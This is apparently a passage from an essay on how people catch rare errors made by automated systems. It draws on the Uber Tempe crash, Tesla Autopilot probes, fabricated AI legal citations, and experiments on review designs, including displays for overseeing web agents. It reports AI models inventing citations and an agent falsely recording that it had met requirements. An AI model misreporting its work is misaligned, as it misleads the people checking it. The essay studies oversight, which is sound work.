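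The revert rates suggest that bad changes are still fairly common. If developers undo about one change in ten, for whatever reason, reviewers encounter bad changes about as often as people in an easy laboratory search encounter targets, and far more often than once in a thousand. The high miss rates in these studies come mainly from defects that are hard to see and from reviewers having too much to read, so the rates would still be high even if rarity had no effect.

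## Accident and incident reports

Most monitoring experiments last no more than a few hours. Accident investigators sometimes study people who had supervised a machine for months before it failed. They can also obtain phone records, camera footage and training files, which researchers rarely have for people at work.

### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The independent US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

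The operator's job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to note unusual events on a tablet. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times with the system in control. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

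The system also had smaller failures. About 19 minutes before the crash, it sounded an alert that it was about to disengage, and the operator took the wheel three seconds later. She had almost no such warning of the fatal failure.

| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
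| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never predicts that she will cross | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If only very hard braking could prevent a collision, the software left the braking to the operator and did not alert her to the delay. In signal-detection terms, Uber set a strict criterion for the software and relied on the operator to catch the extra misses. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations.

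Camera footage showed that the operator spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the spot where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

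That diagnosis relies on earlier laboratory research, and the crash can't confirm it. The show began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention didn't fade during the drive as it does in vigilance experiments. She had apparently already decided that the car needed little watching. She may have learned that from months of uneventful driving, but people also use their phones in ordinary cars. Footage from her 73 earlier laps might have shown whether her glances down grew longer as she gained experience. The investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any footage of her before the crash.

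Uber had a rule against phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking the rule and dismissed nine of them. Managers usually looked at the footage only after somebody had reported a problem, so more operators probably broke it. This operator had received an award for her work in the last quarter of 2017. That autumn, Uber had removed the second person from its test cars, so nobody else was there to notice when an operator stopped watching the road.

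The NTSB named Uber's weak oversight as a contributing cause. It recommended that the federal road-safety regulator require companies testing self-driving systems to submit safety assessments, and that the regulator check whether their plans included adequate monitoring of operators' attention. It asked Arizona to require a plan for managing inattentive operators before allowing tests, and Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. By then Uber had put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

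### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Unlike Uber's operators, Tesla's drivers have no shifts, no professional training and no supervisor.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 Tesla crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot being off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

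For 109 crashes, NHTSA could also measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an engaged driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those, for more than ten seconds. The agency concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

These 211 crashes came from a fleet of about two million cars, or roughly one for every 9,600 cars. A typical owner could use Autopilot for years without having one, although many owners must have corrected smaller errors. Laboratories can't reproduce such a long run of good experience. But distracted people also hit visible obstacles when they are driving themselves, so the number of crashes alone is not enough to tell how much Autopilot added to that risk.

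In December 2023 Tesla recalled the cars, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". By January 2026 it had applied the remedy to 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA meanwhile opened another inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

NHTSA has since also investigated Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that still requires constant supervision. In October 2024 it began to examine how the system performs in poor visibility, and in March 2026 it upgraded the case, which by then included nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the new stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles and usually precedes a recall. It also reports that NHTSA found the system fails to warn drivers when glare or fog blinds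 its cameras. As in Tempe, the human is the backup for a failure that the system gives no warning of, and a driver who can see the fog can't tell whether the cameras can see through it.

Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) describes a separate investigation into 58 incidents in which cars ran red lights or broke other traffic laws. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson reported further deaths in crashes where Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. They also questioned how much the public can learn from partly redacted federal records.

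### Invented citations

Text generators have also failed in many documented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls the fake citation the best-known mistake AI makes in legal work.

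Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in nearly eight weeks of the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though some recent decisions may not be in the database yet.

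Charlotin mostly credits better AI for the decline. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no steady improvement among earlier models, though newer ones may well have improved. In its test of 92 legal drafting prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024.

The errors may also have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. A search can expose an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to expose an invented quotation from it. If courts miss more of these errors, the recorded count will fall faster than the actual number of errors.

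Most of the filings provide little evidence about professional checking, because people without lawyers wrote them. In Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64 percent of the 100 entries involved people representing themselves and 18 percent involved lawyers. Lee warns that the figures don't show which group makes more errors.

The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York ruling on a mortgage foreclosure appeal in which a lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that don't exist. The opposing lawyer noticed. In the reply brief, the first lawyer admitted "a serious error" but cited more fictitious cases. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, and the court upheld every order under appeal. Rarity can't explain the later fakes, since the lawyer already knew that the first brief was full of them. The opposing lawyer had something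 to gain from finding the errors, as in economic models where people check only when they benefit from checking.

A British case from November 2026 looks more like a rare error. A senior Crown prosecutor cited a single non-existent precedent to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes the Guardian as understanding that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search.

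Consultancies have also issued reports with faulty citations. The newsletter dustincoledata recounts that in 2025 Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department for A$439,000. The report attributed invented quotations to a real judge, whose name it misspelled, and cited academic papers that did not exist. In 2026 EY withdrew a report after 16 of its 27 citations proved fabricated, misattributed or broken, and KPMG withdrew one in which only 5 of 45 citations checked out.

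Even a very brief check would very likely have caught errors this common. Looking up three of EY's citations at random would have given a 94 percent chance of finding a bad one, and looking up two of KPMG's would have given a 99 percent chance. Either nobody looked, or somebody did and the report went out anyway. These failures suggest that organisations sometimes skip the check altogether, but they don't show how well a diligent checker does when errors are rare.

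### What the reports leave out

Accident investigations begin after a check has failed, so their reports leave out the checks that worked. The Tempe operator was looking down about a third of the time, so if hazards had appeared at random moments, she would have been looking up for about two-thirds of them. If she had braked in time for a pedestrian at one of those moments, the NTSB would have had no crash to investigate.

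Dividing failures by a large total doesn't show how often AI errs. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, counts about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. But in a great many of the 40 million cases nobody used AI, and the 955 include only documented errors. Charlotin likewise says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers only decisions in which a court addressed the problem, not all fake citations.

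Even with a good total, an incident rate may not measure how well people catch errors. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. EVWire reports that incidents occurred in a fraction of 1 percent of sessions. That is a rate of residual errors, and it doesn't measure how often users stopped the car in time.

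Companies have better totals than outsiders, but they also have a reason to present them favourably. Senator Markey's office (2026) argued in a June letter to NHTSA that Tesla's claims about the safety of Full Self-Driving rest on weak and misleading analysis, and that the agency's data have dangerous gaps.

Hindsight also makes errors look easier to catch than they were. After the Tempe crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague standing where the pedestrian had been, and could see her from 637 feet away. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look. The NTSB allowed for some of this by assuming that even an attentive driver might not have noticed the pedestrian until the road straightened, 243 feet before the crash site. NHTSA's visibility times are harder to interpret, because an analyst who knows what the car hit can pick it out of a scene in which the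 driver had many things to watch.

### From cases to a catch rate

Calculating a catch rate requires counting both catches and misses, but the Tesla investigation counted only misses. Drivers would have caught half of Autopilot's dangerous errors if they prevented another 211 crashes of the same kind, and 99 percent if they prevented about 20,900.

Uber already collected some of the missing data. After each takeover, the tablet showed the operator two icons, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for merely odd behaviour by the system. Engineers could replay the takeover in a simulator to see whether the software would have crashed if left in control. Suppose that operators took over 200 times, that 40 of those takeovers were necessary, and that two crashes happened because nobody took over. The operators' catch rate would be 40 out of 42, or 95 percent. Engineers would also have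 to search the recordings for close calls that the operators missed, because counting only crashes as misses makes the catch rate look too high.

A company could test whether rarity matters by calculating this rate for successive versions of its software. If the same operators caught a smaller share of dangerous errors as those errors became rarer, that would support the argument from rarity, provided the remaining errors were no harder to notice. At 42 dangerous errors per million miles and a catch rate near 50 percent, a company would need more than two million miles to estimate one version's catch rate to within 10 percentage points.

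Human checking is easier to measure in documents, because software can check whether most citations exist. A law firm could save every AI draft and every filed version and compare the two. If the drafts contained 50 fake citations and the filings 5, the lawyers caught 90 percent. The firm could learn this without a scandal, and could see whether the share changed when it bought a better model.

Researchers have begun to measure how many fabricated references get past review. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Russinovich and colleagues that roughly one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and the computer-security conference USENIX Security contained at least two references that were probably fabricated. An automated check found them for a few cents per paper. Such checks can mistake a real but poorly indexed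 reference for a fake. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) accounts for this by measuring the share of references in scientific papers that match no known work, then subtracting the share that matched none before language models came into use.

Both methods give the rate of errors left in published papers. To turn that into a catch rate, researchers would also need to know how many fake references the AI put in the drafts, which authors rarely keep and journals never see.

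## Tests of designs meant to keep rare errors detectable

Attempts to raise checkers' catch rate by making them search more thoroughly have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Researchers showed searchers which parts of a display their eyes had not yet visited, filmed them as they worked, or presented each display in two halves, but people still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. Some designs that change the job itself have done better.

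### Making errors seem less rare

One approach is to add extra targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an early test by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage. Only 2 percent held a target, and the searchers got no feedback. Among these images the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 in which half held a target, and they gave feedback after each image in a burst. The searchers then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had only loosened their criterion for reporting a target. In later tests with cytologists and airport screeners, d′ rose as well. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

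Becker and colleagues tried scattering the extra targets through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 percent of which held a T. Some students also got 50 extra displays, all with a T, in a burst halfway through, and others got them at random points. Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts than they did without the extra displays, and the gains were similar. In the last experiment, with 81 students, extra displays raised the share of targets found from 68.7 to 74.4 percent.

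The students' false alarms did not rise measurably, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that the students had become better at finding targets. This is weak evidence, because the students almost never raised false alarms. If they had only become more willing to report a target, by enough to explain the gain, each student would have raised less than one extra false alarm, which the experiment could easily have missed.

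The gain also depended on the kind of target. In the second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the extra displays held a T, they found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os. Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, and they less often missed a target by failing to look at it.

This limits what an insurer gains by planting errors among its clerk's entries. If it plants transposed digits, the clerk will probably catch more transposed digits, but not more amounts in the wrong currency. Planting the AI's own past mistakes helps only until a better model makes new kinds of mistakes. Schemes that pay checkers for each planted error they correct have the same weakness if checkers learn which kinds of error earn the bonus.

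Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double reading in a simulated breast screening programme. With double reading, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. With planted targets, one person searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always held a target, which raised prevalence from 4 to 44 percent. People found somewhat more of the real targets when others were planted. But in the more realistic of the two experiments, which used blurred discs as tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 percent, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but advised against one.

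### Feedback and probabilities

An employer can also change the feedback people get. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous cells. A third of the pictures were test items. Participants were told the right answers to these, and the prizes depended on them. Blasts appeared in 20 percent of the other pictures. They appeared in 20 percent of the test items for some participants and 50 percent for others.

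Participants whose test items were 20 percent blasts missed 35 to 40 percent of the blasts among the other pictures and wrongly flagged 10 to 15 percent of the healthy cells. When half the test items were blasts, participants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. Yet the change in test items raised the share of blasts across all the pictures only from 20 to 30 percent. The prizes may explain some of the effect. When half of the scored pictures show blasts, a neutral criterion wins the most points, so participants had a reason to flag cells more readily even if their sense of how common blasts were did not change.

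Some participants gave a probability that each picture showed a blast instead of answering yes or no. Epping and colleagues then corrected these probabilities using the test items, for which they knew the truth. If p is the stated probability, the corrected one, f, satisfies

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α · ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The constants α and β come from fitting the formula to the test items. With α = 1 and β = 1.1, for example, a stated 30 percent becomes 56 percent. The researchers averaged the answers of nine people for each picture, and corrected both the individual answers and the averages. When 20 percent of the test items were blasts, groups who answered yes or no missed 28 percent of the blasts. With the corrected probabilities, groups missed about 9 percent and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the healthy cells.

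Correcting only the individual answers had the opposite effect. Individuals then missed nearly 60 percent of the blasts, and their false alarm rate fell to about 3 percent. The miss rate is close to what we would expect under signal detection theory, since an ideal checker with the individuals' d′ of about 1.5 who wants to be right as often as possible would miss about 57 percent of the targets at 20 percent prevalence. The correction brought individuals' answers closer to ideal for someone who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. If misses are worse, the employer should act even when the probability of a blast is well below 50 percent.

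This suggests a use for probabilities even where only one person checks each item. The insurer could ask the clerk how likely each entry is to be wrong and decide for itself which entries to send to a colleague, so the clerk would no longer set the criterion. But the insurer would need a stock of known errors to interpret the clerk's answers, and a clerk who hasn't read the letter can't give a useful probability.

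### Sorting items by suspicion

An employer can direct people to the items where errors are more common, instead of making errors seem more common than they are. Suppose an AI processes 100,000 items and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 0.5 percent. A second system, the flagger, marks 90 percent of the errors and wrongly marks 5 percent of the correct items. The flagged pile then contains 450 errors among 5,425 items, or 8.3 percent. The other pile contains 50 errors among 94,575 items, or 0.05 percent.

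The table shows how an ideal checker with a d′ of 2 would perform if they read every item and if they read only the flagged ones. As in the earlier examples, a missed error costs £50, a false alarm costs £1 and each item takes thirty seconds.

| | Read everything | Read only the flagged pile |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of reading | 833 | 45 |
| Errors caught | 311 | 432 |
| Errors left | 189 | 68 |
| False alarms | 4,520 | 2,005 |

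Reading only the flagged twentieth of the items leaves about a third as many errors, partly because the checker can use a looser criterion for calling an item wrong when errors are common. Reading the unflagged items as well would take nearly 800 more hours and catch about ten more errors.

These results depend on how well the flagger works. If it caught fewer than about two-thirds of the errors, reading only the items it flagged would leave more errors than reading everything. A second leading AI model might well fall short, since the error correlations measured by Hossain and colleagues imply that one leading model catches only about 40 percent of another's errors. The checker's d′ might also be lower on the flagged items, because the correct ones among them resemble errors closely enough to have been wrongly flagged.

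It is also hard to notice when the flagger gets worse. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged items would have only a 41 percent chance of containing any error. If the flagger's catch rate fell from 90 to 80 percent, the expected number of errors in the sample would rise only from about 0.5 to 1.

An AI can also do its own sorting if it gives an accurate probability with each answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with people who judged whether factual statements were true. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements given 70 percent were true. First they measured how often 1,501 people were right at each level of the AI's confidence. When the AI was unsure, people were right more often than it was. When it gave a probability below 33 percent or above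 69 percent, people would have done better if they had always followed it.

The researchers therefore let the AI decide the confident cases alone, and tested this and other arrangements on new participants.

| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people without AI decide the rest | 74.7% |
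| AI decides confident cases, people who see its probability decide the rest | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases worked best, and showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They also spent less time on these cases.

The advantage of dividing the work shrinks as the AI improves. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated how the best arrangement would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web and was right on 86.4 percent of statements. People would decide 13.9 percent of the cases, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, and would add 0.4 percentage points of accuracy instead of 2.3. The estimate assumes people would respond to the new model's probabilities as participants in 2024 responded to GPT-4o's.

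An AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time would send people very few items if its probabilities are accurate. At most about one item in 300 could have a 31 percent or greater chance of being wrong, because otherwise those items alone would produce more errors than the AI makes. Errors would be common among the items people read. But an AI whose probabilities are inaccurate can be confidently wrong, and under this arrangement nobody would look at those errors. An employer for whom a missed error is very damaging should therefore send people far more cases than the arrangement that maximises accuracy does.

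### Changing how people judge

People may miss fewer rare targets if they are asked which item looks most like the target. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, researchers told people to pick that item in every display, whether or not a target was there. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, the low-prevalence effect was strong with the usual instructions and undetectable with the new ones.

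The drawback is that people pick something every time, even though few displays contain a target. Becker and colleagues report that Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore asked people to pick the most suspicious item and then say whether it was a target. The low-prevalence effect returned in the second answer. The method could still work if the final decision doesn't depend on the same person's judgement. For example, the clerk could pick the most doubtful entry in every batch of 20, and the insurer could phone that customer. Phoning one customer in 20 is worthwhile only if errors are expensive.

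Another design shows the AI's output only after the person has given a first answer. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), 20 students searched mammograms, a tenth of which contained a pasted-in tumour. Red boxes marked suspicious areas from the start in one session, but in the other they appeared only after the student had answered, and the student could then change the answer. Students missed 29 percent of the tumours when the boxes were there from the start and 21 percent when they appeared later, and showing them later did not increase false alarms.

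Oddly, the later boxes helped most when they marked the wrong place. Students spent only about half a second on the second look, so they probably did not search again. Kunar suggests that a box made them think they had overlooked something and change their answer to "yes". Since they did not have to point to the tumour, they got credit for a hit even if they had accepted a box around healthy tissue. A woman called back for the wrong spot might still have her cancer found, but a clerk who corrects the wrong field of a claim leaves the error in place.

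When the box was in the right place, students missed more tumours if they saw it later (11 percent instead of 6), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer. Kunar also let students choose whether to see the boxes. They asked for them on only 34 percent of the images and missed 32 percent of the tumours, compared with 26 percent when the boxes were always there from the start, but false alarms fell from 30 to 17 percent. An optional warning system may therefore save work mainly because people often choose not to use it.

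Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, go further and never show people the AI's answer. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Berger and colleagues calculated how well this would have worked on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on skin cancer, deepfake videos, hotel reviews and other material. In all ten, the tree was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. A second person was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

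The tree did worse, though, at rejecting the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided against the AI 47 percent of the time. People who received the AI's advice and disagreed with it kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases, and people who received its advice too often rejected correct advice.

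The clerk would read each letter and enter the amount without seeing the AI's entry, and software would compare the two. This design is attractive for rare errors because nobody has to search for them. The clerk's task also stays the same as the AI improves, so the clerk has no reason to become less careful.

But the people have to be good at that task. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, each person working alone is wrong on 5 percent, and the AI and the people all err independently. The tree corrects nine of the AI's ten errors but introduces about 25 new ones, in cases where both people wrongly disagree with the AI. The total rises from 10 to 26. If each person is wrong on 1 percent of cases, only about one error remains. The tree makes fewer errors than this AI alone only if each person is wrong on less than about 3 percent.

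The clerk would probably pass that test, but radiologists would not. Two clerks who misread the same letter would not always enter the same wrong amount. The NHS arbitration study by Warren and colleagues comes close to testing the tree on professionals, and in that study the AI arrangement found barely more cancers than two human readers.

### Better displays

When an AI agent does a long task, such as a web search with dozens of steps, there is often no second answer to compare, and a person has to read a record of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make this record easier to check. They worked with Magentic-UI, a system from Microsoft Research whose agent operates a web browser. In a first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used it for several tasks. One task was to work out how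 much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts at it produced a wrong answer.

The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the steps where the agent had dealt with each one. Twelve other employees judged eight finished answers, four with the old display and four with the new. Half of the answers were wrong.

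| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The researchers consider the difference in accuracy too small to be meaningful. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display's small advantage came entirely from two correct answers that people accepted with it but rejected with the old one. With the new display, people caught errors faster but were more confident when they missed one.

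Part of the reason may be that the display repeated the agent's own mistakes. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display put a green tick beside it. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach had seemed reasonable. Half of the answers were wrong and people had several minutes for each, so they did not accept wrong answers because errors were rare. A display that summarises an agent's account of its work can help people follow that account, but it gives them little independent evidence that it is true.

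*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The choice of method had more effect on how often people came across harmful actions than on how well they corrected them. This fits the sorting example, in which most of the gain comes from deciding what people look at.

### Letting machines do the search

Software can find some errors without a human searcher. The insurer's software could check that the amount entered matches the sum of the items in the letter, as software can already find citations to cases that don't exist and damaged placeholders in translations. Such a check works as well on the ten-thousandth entry as on the first. But it also removes the errors that are easiest to define, so those left for the clerk are rarer and harder to spot.

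Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They can miss whatever their authors did not think of, as the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* showed. A formal proof establishes that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from fixed rules, so nobody has to look through the proof for mistakes.

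Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude found bugs in some of the libraries and had to fix them before proving those properties.

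People still have to check the specification, the statement of what the proof is meant to establish. A proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it wouldn't cover larger inputs or show that the program gives the right results. The billing code in *Looks Fine to Me*, which ignored refunds, could have been proved to add up every charge correctly. To find the mistake, a person would have had to notice that the specification didn't mention refunds.

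Checking a specification is a better job for a person than reading every program. A specification is usually much shorter than the code, and someone can read it once with care instead of checking thousands of changes that are nearly all fine. But a mistake in the specification affects every program that relies on it. If AI comes to write specifications too, and nearly always gets them right, the people who approve them will again be looking for rare errors. Many tasks also have no specification that a machine could check, such as summarizing a patient's record without misleading the reader.

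### Tests with professionals, and over time

Most of these designs have had only short tests, often on students, with errors or targets far more common than one in a thousand.

| Design | Who took part | How often there was something to find | Time or work per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered extra targets | Students | 10% for each target | About 400 to 650 displays |
| Half-positive feedback | Users of a labelling app | 20% | At least 200 images |
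| AI decides confident cases | Adults recruited online | AI wrong on 27% | 40 statements |
| Boxes after one's own search | Students | 10% | Two sessions of about two hours |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | Mixed, including dermatologists | AI wrong on 23% | Calculated from earlier studies |
| New display for agents' work | Technology employees | 50% | One hour |

Sorting cases by risk has the strongest evidence from real work. In the MASAI trial, the number of radiologists who read each mammogram depended on an AI risk score. The trial lasted more than a year and a half, and cancer occurred at its ordinary rate. A radiologist still read the low-risk scans, so the trial did not test leaving them unread.

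Airports have used planted targets the longest. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take more training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may also have differed in other ways, such as having better training. Students in the probe experiments improved only on the kinds of target they had practised, so screeners who are good at finding projected guns may not be good at finding a new kind of bomb.

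The airport system also lets managers estimate how often checkers catch errors, which is hard to measure otherwise. If the insurer planted errors in 2 percent of its entries, a clerk working full days would check about 19 of them a day, and within a week the insurer could estimate the clerk's catch rate for those kinds of error to within 10 percentage points. Using only the better AI's own errors, about one a day, the same estimate would take roughly five months, and the insurer would first have to find every error the clerk had missed.
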